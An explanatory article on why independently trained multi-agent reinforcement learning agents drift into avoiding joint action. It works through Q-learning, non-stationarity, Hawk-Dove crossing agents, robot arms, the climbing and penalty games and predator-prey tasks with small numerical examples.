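# Why independently trained agents may avoid interacting, and what that does to cooperation

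## What independent learning is and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as robots in a warehouse or cars changing lanes, learn in a shared environment. The simplest way to train them is to give each one a single-agent method and let it treat the others as part of the environment. An agent that learns this way is called an independent learner.

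Independent learners often do well, but sometimes they settle into avoidance, where each agent gives up the gains from acting with others and chooses what it can do alone. For example, two robots that could move a table together may each end up carrying chairs.

### Policies, games and equilibria

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, given what it observes. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less than earlier ones. Q-learning, a widely used method, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$, and after each step moves the estimate towards what has just happened:

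$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,y, \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)$$

The target $y$ adds the reward $r$ just received to the discounted estimate for the best action $b$ in the next state $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never find a better one, so it also needs exploration, which means trying actions that do not currently look best. A common method is to act at random on a small fraction of steps.

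The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, in which the agents act at the same time and their combined actions determine the next state and each agent's reward. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) defines the game by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function, a reward function for each agent and a discount factor. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under the joint action $\mathbf{a}$, which consists of every agent's action at that step. The game is fully cooperative if all agents receive the same reward and fully competitive if their rewards sum to zero. Most situations of practical interest lie in between.

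What agent $i$ can expect to earn now depends on everybody's policy:

$$V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t, s_{t+1}) \;\middle|\; \pi_i, \pi_{-i}, s_0 = s\right]$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all agents except $i$. No policy is simply the best one any more. There is only a best response, the policy that earns an agent most, given fixed policies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone, so that each policy is a best response to the rest. As Zhang and his co-authors note, a discounted Markov game with finitely many states and actions always has at least one equilibrium, and it may have several. Nothing in the definition makes an equilibrium good. If lifting a table alone is useless, two robots that never try to lift it are in equilibrium.

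### The independent learner

In their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) define independent learning as each agent learning only from its own past observations, actions and rewards. Independent learners are usually contrasted with joint-action learners, which, according to *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (2023), know that other agents exist and can observe what they do. Tan compared independent hunter agents with ones that shared information as early as 1993.

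An independent learner can still observe its partner. In the textbook's example, each agent sees the whole grid, including its partner. But the learner has no way to treat the partner as something that chooses and learns. It estimates values only for its own actions, so it averages together outcomes that depended on someone else. Albrecht and his co-authors illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. If an agent plays rock twice, beating scissors for +1 and losing to paper for −1, its estimate for rock averages out at 0. A learner that stores values for pairs of actions would keep the two results separate.

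Independent learning avoids two problems with central learning, which trains one policy to pick an action for every agent. First, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With six actions each, three agents have 216 joint actions and five have 7,776, while an independent learner still chooses among six. Second, central learning needs a communication channel between the controller and the agents, which physically separate machines may not have.

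Albrecht and colleagues compared independent and central Q-learning on a small foraging task. Two agents on an 11-by-11 grid had to collect a light item, which either could take alone, and a heavy item, which both had to stand beside and collect at the same moment. The independent learners solved the task faster because each explored 6 actions per state, while the central learner explored 36. Both methods eventually reached the same optimal behaviour, in which one agent walks to the heavy item and waits while the other fetches the light item and then joins it. Independent learners can therefore learn to act together, although this task was easy in two ways: every episode began from the same position, and an agent that waited beside the heavy item lost only time.

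### Why the problem changes under the learner

An independent learner behaves as if its own action and the current state settled what happens next, up to chance. In fact the other agents' actions matter too, and the learner experiences an average over them. The transitions that agent $i$ sees at time $t$ in training are

$$P_i^t(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j^t(a_j \mid s)$$

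The formula averages the true probability of reaching $s'$ over every combination of actions $a_{-i}$ that the other agents might choose, weighting each combination by how likely they are to choose it. Only the true transition function $P$ is part of the environment. The weights, given by the product on the right, come from the other agents' policies and change whenever those agents learn. $P_i^t$ therefore generally changes too, unless the other agents' actions don't affect the outcome. The agent's rewards are averaged in the same way. The change in one agent's environment caused by other agents changing their policies is called non-stationarity.

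Suppose that lifting a table earns a robot a reward of 10 if its partner lifts at the same moment, and nothing otherwise. The partner lifts 80% of the time, so lifting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. If the partner's policy then changes so that it lifts only 30% of the time, lifting is worth 3, even though the table and the room haven't changed.

If the robot can also carry a chair alone for a guaranteed 4, its best response is now the chair instead of the table. Its estimates take time to reflect this. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for lifting the table would still average about 4.7 after ten more attempts. If the partner went back to lifting 80% of the time, the estimate would also be slow to recover, because by then the robot would hardly ever lift.

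Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, make the same point in terms of returns: an agent's expected reward can change while its own policy and the environment both stay fixed. Learning by trial and error assumes that it won't. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, explain that in a stationary environment an action taken in a given state keeps the same expected reward, so past experience remains a guide. When expected rewards change enough, past experience is worthless. The usual proofs that single-agent methods converge also stop applying.

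A change in one agent's behaviour can cause further changes in another's. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) describes repeated rock-paper-scissors in which one agent favours paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first reacts to that, and the cycle continues.

How much this matters depends on the setting. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls the change in $P_i^t$ "kernel drift". The experiments ran Q-learners on square grids with sides of 8 to 32 cells, where agents filled between 3% and 50% of the cells and all had to reach a single goal. On small, sparse grids, the whole group reliably arrived and learning was stable. Success fell sharply as the grids grew or filled up, and was close to zero in the crowded ones.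 Both drift and noise in the updates contributed to the failures, with noise dominating in the densest grids, where drift weakened.

Two things limit what one can conclude from the experiment. The agents shared one neural network and one store of experience, which makes them less independent than the word "independent" suggests. And when Yamaguchi removed the labels that distinguished the agents, learning errors became small and steady, which he interprets as a sign that drift had disappeared. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the formula, because a shared policy that is still learning also changes every agent's transitions.

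### Three arrangements that go by similar names

People describe agents as "independently trained" in at least three situations, and the problem is stationary in two of them.

Agents may train alone and meet only afterwards. Training alone gives each agent a stationary problem, but one that leaves out the agents it will later meet. *Interaction-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents with Individual Goals* (Mohseni-Kabir, Isele and Fujimura, 2019) used solo training as the first stage of a method for simulated cars and robots whose paths cross. The agents would have collided if they had simply run their solo policies together.

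In independent learning proper, agents instead learn at the same time, in the same environment, without exchanging messages. The problem is then not stationary, because every partner's update changes the product of policies in the formula. Mohseni-Kabir and her co-authors identify one way this can go wrong. Agents rarely learn at the same speed, so one agent adapts its policy to what the others currently do, which is poor early in training. The others then adapt to that policy, and the group ends up visiting only the mediocre parts of the environment.

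In *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amato (2026) adds that methods of this kind usually implicitly assume that all agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time on the same stretch of experience. When each agent instead learned from its own random sample of past experience, performance became noisy and unstable. Independent learners may therefore depend on synchronized training even if they never communicate.

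An agent may also learn beside partners whose policies stay fixed. The averaged transitions then stay fixed too, and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) points out that single-agent methods suffice. A fixed policy can still produce varied behaviour. For example, a partner that copies the learner's previous move follows an unchanging rule, but the learner needs a record of recent moves to recognise it. If learning goes well, the agent finds a best response to these particular partners, which may itself be avoidance. If a partner lifts the table 30% of the time and will never change, carrying chairs is correct. It is a missed opportunity only if the partner could have learned to lift more often. Agents can take turns learning while the others stay fixed, but they then need some way to know whose turn it is.

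### From simpler learning to avoidance

The argument that links independent learning to avoidance has four steps.

1. Leaving interaction out makes each agent's learning problem simpler, and sometimes more stable.
2. As a result the agents rarely try joint behaviour, or they try it and value it badly.
3. Each agent settles on what works alone.
4. The loss grows when the agents do not share a goal.

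An independent learner always has a smaller problem than a central one, but that problem is stable only while the other agents' policies stay fixed. When agents learn simultaneously, each agent's problem changes as the others learn.

The two robots show how joint behaviour disappears. Suppose both have drifted to carrying chairs and explore by acting at random on 5% of steps, choosing between table and chair with equal chance. Each then tries to lift the table on 2.5% of steps, so lifting is worth 10 × 0.025 = 0.25 to either robot, compared with 4 for carrying a chair. The two lift together about once in 1,600 steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, a joint lift raises the estimate from 0.25 to roughly 1.2, and the failed lifts that follow lower it again. Each robot's estimate is accurate, given what the other does. Neither would gain by lifting more on its own, though both would earn 10 instead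 of 4 if they switched together.

The rarity of successful joint action is only part of the problem. Even an agent that often tries its part in the joint action may rate it below a safe alternative, because its estimate averages the good outcome with the results of all the partner's other choices. This is called relative overgeneralisation, and it is most severe where a failed attempt carries a penalty.

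Independent learning does not always lead to avoidance. The robots carry chairs only because their partners lifted less than 40% of the time, the point at which the table and the chair are worth the same. If both had started above 40% and stayed there, the same learning rule would have led them to choose the table. The foragers on the grid did learn to wait for each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says independent learning works in practice on simple cooperative tasks but is likely to struggle in competitive or complex cooperative ones. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) lists successes in both cooperative and mixed settings. "Simple" is a vague criterion, because the robots' problem has only two actions and no spatial layout, and they can still get stuck carrying chairs.

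### Two senses of "self-centred"

Critics of independent learning sometimes call the agents self-centred, which can mean that an agent learns only from its own information or that it pursues only its own reward. The two often occur together, but neither implies the other. In the cooperative problems that Amato treats, each independent learner ignores what its partners see and do but learns from a reward shared by the whole team. By contrast, Mohseni-Kabir and colleagues compared their own method with agents that each had a private goal but were given the other agents' actions during training. That is a form of centralised training, which uses the observations, actions or rewards of several agents together, even if each agent later acts alone.

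Here, a self-centred policy is one that pursues only the agent's own reward, regardless of how it affects what others receive or learn. More information does not make a policy less self-centred. If moving the table rewards only one of the robots, the other has no reason to lift, however well it can predict its partner. According to Maisonhaute and colleagues, a basic difference from single-agent learning is that agents that each maximise an individual reward may not produce an efficient collective outcome.

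The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. This makes the game a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so.

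Independent learners do not always converge to that equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues report an analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes of an idealised form of independent Q-learning with vanishingly small learning steps. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, these learners can behave chaotically and never settle, yet earn a higher average reward than they would at the equilibrium.

### Five ways of treating partners that change

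Treating other agents as part of the environment is one of several ways to learn alongside them. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning algorithms into five categories by how they handle partners whose behavior changes, and illustrate each category with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

The crudest option is to ignore changes in a partner's strategy. The learner assumes its partner has a fixed strategy, such as defecting three times in four, and works out a best response. If the partner later switches to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the learned policy is out of date. Plain Q-learning works this way. Early joint-action learners do too, even though they observe their partners' actions, because they treat those observations as evidence about a fixed strategy. When a partner changes, they need a great deal of contrary evidence before their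 estimate moves.

Other algorithms forget, meaning that they let recent experience override older experience, so they can follow a partner that changes gradually. One of them, WoLF-PHC, adjusts its learning rate as it learns. It was designed for use by both players, and its guarantees don't hold against a different kind of learner.

A learner that knows more about its partner can respond to particular types of partner. It might know that the partner switches at random among a few listed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and prepare for each. Or it might assume that the partner is trying to minimise the learner's reward, and plan for that. Such preparation works as long as the assumption holds, but a strategy missing from the list can defeat it.

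Without a list of possible strategies, the learner can build a model of the partner's current play from observed behaviour, derive a policy from it, and start again when the partner's play no longer fits. A good algorithm of this type also recognises when the partner returns to an old strategy and reuses what it learned before. The approach relies on the partner changing strategy infrequently, and it does not account for the possibility that the partner is modelling the learner.

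Theory of mind, which in this literature means reasoning about the other agent's reasoning, deals with that last possibility. The learner starts from a set of basic strategies that the partner might attribute to it, computes the partner's best response to those, and then computes its own best response to a mixture of the two levels. It can repeat this process at higher levels. Someone has to specify the basic strategies in advance, and the amount of computation can become very large.

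The survey orders the categories by how sophisticated their assumptions are, not by how well the algorithms perform. An independent learner can use the ignoring and forgetting approaches, since both can work from an agent's own rewards alone. Most of the algorithms in the other three categories need to observe what partners do, and some also need to see partners' payoffs.

Even a learner that predicts its partner perfectly may take the partner's future learning as given. Opponent shaping instead takes account of how a learner's own behaviour changes what another learner will come to do. Papoudakis and colleagues describe a version called LOLA. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the numbers that define two agents' policies, an ordinary learner improves $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, its own value against the partner as it is now. A LOLA learner improves $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$,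 where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the partner's next learning step, and accounts for its own influence on that step. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this led to tit-for-tat and cooperation, even though the agent was still maximising only its own reward.

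## Robots and navigators that keep out of each other's way

Robots whose paths cross have to keep apart physically. This counts as avoidance, in the sense used so far, only if they give up something they could have gained by acting together, and often they give up nothing.

### Two agents crossing a grid

Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two agents to pass each other on a 64-by-64 grid. Each agent started at one edge and had to reach the opposite one. In one layout the agents faced each other, and in the other their paths crossed at right angles. Neither layout favoured either agent.

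Each agent received a reward only when it reached its target edge. It received a large penalty for hitting the other agent or leaving the grid on the wrong side, and a small penalty for every time step until it arrived, so shorter routes scored higher. It saw the grid as an image with separate layers for its own position, the other agent's position and the target edge, and it kept several recent images so that it could detect movement. The agents learned by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-term reward of each action.

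Despite the symmetry between the agents, one learned to travel in a straight line and the other learned to keep clear of it, rather than both swerving a little. The second agent stepped aside when the two faced each other and waited for the first to pass when their paths crossed at right angles.

According to Reddi and Vinnicombe, chance early in training decides which agent gets which role. Both agents begin by finding a rough route. The first to reach its target has only the time penalties left to reduce, so it refines its route into a straight line. The other agent now has a partner that behaves much the same way every time and never swerves, so its best response is to get out of the way. Once it does, the first agent has no reason to change course.

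### Why the unequal roles last

Reddi and Vinnicombe reduce the game to two strategies, "straight" and "avoid". An agent that crosses in a straight line gets $r_s$, one that takes time to avoid the other gets $r_a$, and one that collides gets $r_d$. The payoffs are ordered $r_s > r_a > r_d$, but the paper reports no measured values for them.

They compare the result to Hawk-Dove, a model from biology in which a hawk fights for a resource and a dove gives way. Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives an example in which the resource is worth 2 and an injury subtracts 10 from a player's payoff. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the resource or being injured, so the average payoff is (2 − 10)/2 = −4. When two doves meet, each gets 1 on average.

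| A's strategy | B's strategy | Crossing: A, B | Hawk-Dove: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight / hawk | straight / hawk | $r_d$, $r_d$ | −4, −4 |
| straight / hawk | avoid / dove | $r_s$, $r_a$ | 2, 0 |
| avoid / dove | straight / hawk | $r_a$, $r_s$ | 0, 2 |
| avoid / dove | avoid / dove | $r_a$, $r_a$ | 1, 1 |

Suppose A goes straight and B avoids. If B switched to going straight, it would collide and get $r_d$ instead of $r_a$. If A switched to avoiding, it would get $r_a$ instead of $r_s$. This is a Nash equilibrium, and so is the reverse. Both avoiding is not an equilibrium, because either agent could gain by going straight.

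Suppose an agent earns 10 for a straight crossing, 8 for one with a detour and −100 for a collision. If the other agent goes straight with probability $p$, going straight earns $10(1-p) - 100p = 10 - 110p$ on average, while avoiding always earns 8. Going straight is therefore better only if $p$ is below 1/55, or about 2%, so an agent should hold its course only if it can be almost certain that the other will give way. Once one agent's probability of going straight exceeds 1/55, the other does better by avoiding it, which makes going straight safer for the first.

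Both agents going straight with probability 1/55 is also an equilibrium, but a small departure by one of them is enough to set off this process. Biologists usually apply Hawk-Dove to a large population whose members meet at random, where a mixture of strategies can be stable. With Memorial University's numbers, the stable mixture is 20% hawks and 80% doves. Both strategies then earn 0.8 per contest on average, so neither spreads at the expense of the other. Two agents that are paired with each other in every episode can instead settle into fixed roles.

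The agent that gives way earns $r_s - r_a$ less than the one that goes straight, or 2 less in the made-up numbers. Together the agents earn 18, compared with 16 if both take the detour. Alternating roles would give them an average of 9 each without changing the total. The Hawk-Dove analogy is loose here because a hawk and a dove together earn the same as two doves. The hawk only takes the dove's share, whereas the agent that goes straight saves time that would otherwise be wasted.

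The payoff argument explains why the roles last once the agents have them, but it does not show that learning will reliably produce them. Reddi and Vinnicombe do not report how many training runs or collisions there were. It is also unclear how independent the agents were. The paper defines separate policy parameters for each agent, but in an abstract under the same title, Reddi (2025) writes that one neural network controlled both. A shared network can still produce two roles because each agent observes itself in a different position. For example, the network might learn that an agent starting on the left goes straight.

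### When keeping apart has a cost

Whether agents that keep apart are giving something up depends on what they could have achieved together. One can test this by comparing their combined result with that of the best joint behaviour available to them, given the same bodies, information and environment:

$$\text{loss} = \max_{\boldsymbol{\pi}} \sum_i V_i^{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s_0) \; - \; \sum_i V_i^{\text{learned}}(s_0)$$

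The first term is the highest total value that any set of policies $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ could achieve from the starting state $s_0$, and the second is the total the agents actually achieve. In the simplified crossing game the loss is zero, since no combination of strategies earns more than 18. For the two robots that earn 4 each by carrying chairs when they could earn 10 each by moving the table, the loss is 20 − 8 = 12. The Stag Hunt, in which hunters can catch large prey only together, has the same structure.

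Adding up the agents' rewards can obscure which agents gain and which lose, and the total means little if the rewards are on different scales. A stricter test is whether some joint behaviour would leave every agent better off. This is possible in the table example but not in the crossing example, because the agent that goes straight at the crossing already gets the most it can.

In practice, the best joint behaviour may be unknown. Finding a better one than the agents' current behaviour shows that they could do better, but failing to find one does not show that they are already doing as well as they can. Two agents may also do better together than they would apart and still fall well short of the best.

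In a narrow corridor, keeping out of the way is the right choice if only one agent does it. In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider two vehicles that meet in a corridor and have to swap positions. Either can pull into a waiting lane while the other drives past, but both have to settle on which one waits. If both wait or both press on, they get stuck, and each loses far more time than the few seconds needed to give way.

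Qi and colleagues cite news reports of self-driving cars from a single company blocking one another at narrow junctions and in car parks, which they attribute to the cars running identical strategies. Two identical agents in a symmetric situation make the same choice, so they fail when the solution needs them to take different roles. Roles learned in training don't fully solve the problem. If two pairs of agents separately learned to cross the grid, and the agents from each pair that learned to go straight later met, they would collide.

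With Qi and colleagues' own method, agents don't choose their roles until they meet. Each agent keeps a number for how strongly it leans towards one solution, and updates it by watching the other agent move. The update rule amplifies small differences, so a slight lead by one vehicle soon settles which goes first, without any messages. In three case studies, agents using the method coordinated with every agent they met that was willing to carry out one of the acceptable solutions.

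### Robot arms that learned alone

Agents whose paths cross only need to avoid each other, but two robot arms passing an object between them must also coordinate. *Coordinated Diffusion* (Peters, Ferranti and colleagues, 2026) tests how far arms can do this when each has only trained alone. The arms learned by imitating demonstrations rather than from rewards, so neither had to adapt to a partner that was still learning.

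The task was to move a 5 cm cube from one side of a table to the other. At 1.8 m, the table was too wide for either arm to reach across. The policy was trained on 1,000 simulated demonstrations with a single arm. In half of the data, the arm picked up and placed a cube within reach. In the other half, it returned to its resting position to leave room for a second arm that would be added later. The policy's inputs were the arm's own position and movement and the cube's position, but nothing about a second arm.

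These are diffusion policies, which start with random numbers and turn them into a sequence of movements by removing noise in small steps. To combine two of them, Peters and colleagues give each joint plan $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, a_2)$ the probability

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)} \; e^{-J(s,\mathbf{a})/\lambda} \; p_1(a_1 \mid s_1)\, p_2(a_2 \mid s_2)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the arms' separate policies assign to their own parts of the plan, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are what those policies observe. A person writes the cost function $J$, which is high for bad joint plans. A smaller constant $\lambda$ gives the cost more weight, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

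For example, suppose each arm alone would reach for the cube half the time and hold back half the time. Without the cost term, both reach in 25% of cases, neither does in 25%, and exactly one does in 50%. If the cost term multiplies the weight of the first two outcomes by $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, exactly one arm reaches in about 95% of cases. But the cost term can only reweight plans to which the separate policies already give some probability. If neither arm had learned to hold back, no cost function could make one do so. Although the arms trained alone, someone had chosen their training data with a partner in mind.

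The cost function penalised plans that left the cube far from the goal or brought the arms' grippers within 30 cm of each other, and it encouraged whichever arm was closer to go to the cube. At each noise-removal step, a central controller sampled possible joint plans, simulated their effects and steered both arms towards plans with lower cost-function values. On real arms, the left one picked up the cube, put it down where the right one could reach it, and retreated. This retreat was part of the cooperation, since it made room for the right arm to take the cube to the goal.

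Peters and colleagues then removed the parts of the guidance that depended on the other arm. They dropped the collision penalty and always encouraged both arms to go to the cube, instead of only the closer one. In simulations from 50 starting positions, the arms still completed the task in many cases if they had enough time. The main problem was that both sometimes tried to pick up the cube at once, which led to collisions, delays and sometimes complete failure. The same arms with the same skills could do better with the coordinated guidance, so removing it made them perform below their ability. But the comparison overstates the effect of merely ignoring a partner, because the altered guidance actively sent both arms to the cube.

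The opposite failure, in which both arms hold back, is closer to avoidance. When Peters and colleagues kept only the goal part of the cost function, the arms trained alone did much worse, while a policy trained on two-arm demonstrations did about as well as before. One arm always went for the cube in those demonstrations, so the policy had learned that one arm should. The single-arm policies had learned that holding back is normal, and nothing in their training ruled out both arms holding back at once.

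Training alone also had a clear advantage. With the full cost function, the method finished the task faster and placed the cube more accurately than four methods trained on two-arm demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations, it succeeded 88% of the time, while one of the strongest of those methods succeeded 54% of the time and needed all 1,000 demonstrations to reach 92%. Peters and colleagues attribute this to the smaller range of situations that a single arm has to learn. However, a central controller has to direct both arms while they work.

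### Dangerous company

Sometimes an agent benefits from keeping its distance because the other agent is a threat. In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) trained agents in a simulated room where they could attack each other and pick up items that restored health. Agents outside a shrinking safe zone slowly lost health. The agents shared network parameters, so they weren't strictly independent learners.

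In some versions, two agents played against each other, each earning 1 for every step alive and losing 1 for every step dead. The episode ended once only one was left. The agents learned not to attack an opponent within reach, which was a good outcome for the pair. This fits the rewards, since a kill earned nothing and stopped the killer from earning more by ending the episode. In another version, the episode continued until both were dead, and the agents attacked almost any opponent that came within range.

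Teams of two did worse. In three of the four team versions, both teams' rewards peaked after about 4 million training steps and then fell. At the peak, the agents mostly followed the safe zone and gathered near its centre. By 10 million steps, they often spread out into different corners of the room, even when that meant leaving the zone. After watching them play, Fanti thought it unlikely that they had simply forgotten their earlier skills. He suggested they had learned to see standing near others as dangerous, since an attack did far more damage than being outside the zone.

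Both teams earned less by the end of training than they had earlier in the same game. But an agent that returned to the centre alone would have risked meeting opponents that still attacked almost anyone in range. Staying away may well have been its best response, even though everyone would have done better if all the agents had stopped attacking.

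## Joint actions that are punished when tried alone

In Fanti's survival game, agents kept apart because the others might attack them. Agents can also learn to avoid the best joint action when none of them is a threat and they all receive the same reward. This can happen when the team receives a large penalty if only one agent attempts the action.

### The climbing game

The standard example is the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier (1998) used in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* to study how independent learners coordinate. Two agents simultaneously choose A, B or C, and both receive the payoff in the cell for their pair of choices.

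| | Column agent: A | Column agent: B | Column agent: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row agent: B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row agent: C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents have no conflict of interest, since both do best if they both choose A. But suppose the column agent is still exploring and picks at random. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, work out what the row agent then earns on average:

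- A: (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33
- B: (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.67
- C: (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67

The row agent therefore prefers C, which earns it at most 5. The column agent also prefers C, because its averages against a random partner are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67.

To prefer A, the row agent needs a partner that already plays A most of the time. If the column agent plays A with probability $p$ and is equally likely to play B or C otherwise, A beats C when

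$$11p - 30\,\frac{1-p}{2} > 5\,\frac{1-p}{2}, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{17.5}{28.5} \approx 0.61$$

The same calculation gives 65% for the column agent. Each agent would have to play A about two times in three before the other had a reason to start playing it.

In Claus and Boutilier's runs, the agents first settled on C. The row agent then found that B earns 6 against C, instead of 5, and switched. The column agent followed, because B earns 7 against B. They stayed there, because an agent that tries A while its partner plays B gets −30. Agents that took turns learning would make the same moves from the same starting point, since each move is a best response to the partner's current action.

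Claus and Boutilier also studied the penalty game. Both agents receive 10 if they both choose A or both choose C, 2 if they both choose B, and a penalty $k$ if one chooses A and the other C. They receive 0 for every other combination. Against a partner that chooses at random, A and C each average $(10+k)/3$ and B averages 2/3, so B looks best once $k$ is below −8. The larger the penalty, the less often the agents reached either of the outcomes worth 10.

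But a large penalty doesn't make failure certain. With $k = -100$, ordinary independent Q-learners reached an optimal outcome in 97% of trials after Matignon and colleagues tuned the agents' exploration. The agents chose actions they estimated to be better more often, and a "temperature" set how random the choice was. When the temperature fell by 10% per round, no trial succeeded. At 1% per round, 62% did, and at 0.3%, 97%. At 0.2% the rate dropped back to 73%, perhaps because the agents were still choosing quite randomly when the trial ended after 3,000 rounds. In the climbing game, independent Q-learners reached the best outcome in only 16% of trials, even with tuned exploration.

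### Why seeing the partner's action helped so little

A joint-action learner keeps a separate estimate for each of the nine cells, so it can learn that two As earn 11, which might lead it to choose A. Claus and Boutilier tested both kinds of learner in a simpler game, where matching actions earned 10 and mismatched ones earned nothing. Independent learners coordinated quickly, and joint-action learners did only slightly better.

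This happens because a joint-action learner averages its nine estimates into one value per action, weighting them by how often it has seen its partner play each action. The averaging discards most of the learner's extra information when it acts. If the partner has played at random, the value of A is again −6.33.

Such learners are also slow to notice when their partner changes, which delays the column agent's move from C to B in the climbing game. Claus and Boutilier prove that, if exploration fades in a suitable way, both kinds of learner almost surely reach an equilibrium, but the proof does not guarantee that it will be the best one.

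Claus and Boutilier also tried ways of using the extra information. In one, an agent values each action by the best result it could bring if the partner cooperated. This did badly in the penalty game with $k = -10$, because A and C look equally good and neither agent can tell which the other will pick. Weighting the best result by how likely the partner was to play its part fixed this, and the agents reached an optimal outcome every time. Blending optimistic values with ordinary averages worked as well and lost less reward during learning. They saw little hope of doing the same for independent learners, which have no estimates for joint actions.

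### Relative overgeneralisation and four other problems

Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways for an agent to judge an action $u$ when its partner may choose any action $u'$ from a set $U'$:

$$\text{average: } \frac{1}{|U'|}\sum_{u' \in U'} R(u,u') \qquad\qquad \text{maximum: } \max_{u' \in U'} R(u,u')$$

Relative overgeneralisation, the preference for a safe action over a better joint one, affects agents that judge each action by its average reward. Agents that judge by the maximum reward would value the three actions in the climbing game at 11, 7 and 5, and would choose A at once.

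Matignon and colleagues give a condition on the payoffs under which this is likely. An equilibrium is "shadowed" by another joint action if the lowest payoff an agent could get by leaving the equilibrium alone is less than the lowest payoff any agent could get by leaving the other joint action alone. Leaving A, A or B, B alone can give the team a payoff of −30, whereas the lowest payoff from leaving C, C alone is 0. C, C therefore shadows both equilibria, although it isn't an equilibrium itself.

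Shadowed equilibria are one of five coordination problems in their survey of independent learners with a shared reward. The other four often make it worse:

- Pareto-selection arises when there are several best joint actions that don't mix. In the penalty game, A is right if the partner plays A, and disastrous if it plays C.
- Non-stationarity, as before, means that the value of an action changes as partners learn.
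- Stochasticity means that rewards or transitions are partly random, so an agent can't tell whether a bad result came from its partner or from chance.
- Alter-exploration is the noise that comes from partners' exploration. If each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\varepsilon$, at least one of them explores with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With eight agents exploring 5% of the time, that is 34% of all steps.

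The fourth item in particular gets worse as teams grow. In a multi-agent penalty game with random rewards, ordinary independent Q-learners succeeded in 98% of trials with three agents and 6% with four.

### Predators that stop hunting

The same problem appears in a long-used hunting task. In a common version, eight predators and eight prey move around a 10-by-10 grid. Two predators next to the same prey catch it if they both choose "catch" at the same moment, and the team receives a reward of 10. If only one of them tries, the team is penalized. This problem doesn't arise in hunting tasks that one predator can complete alone.

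Suppose the penalty is 2, two predators are next to a prey, and one expects the other to join in with probability $q$. Ignoring later rewards, an attempt is worth $10q - 2(1-q)$, and doing nothing is worth 0. Trying is better than doing nothing only if $q$ is above 1/6. With a penalty of 4 the threshold is 2/7, and with a penalty of 5 it is 1/3.

Early in training, a predator picks at random among six actions (four moves, waiting and catching), so it chooses "catch" one time in six. At that rate, even a well-placed predator only breaks even on average when it tries to catch, and one with no partner nearby always loses. Once the predators start to choose "catch" less often, the expected reward from each attempt falls.

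Matignon and colleagues had already seen signs of this with just two predators, one prey and a penalty of 50. Of the four methods they compared, ordinary independent Q-learning made the fewest captures but also incurred the fewest penalties. It incurred 2,325 over the last 1,000 trials, while the others incurred 3,333 to 6,109.

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, used the eight-predator task with penalties of increasing size. In a typical failure they describe, all the predators crowd into a corner of the grid and never discover how to hunt. They compared their method, DICG, with agents that each acted only on their own observations and with agents whose policy received everyone's observations.

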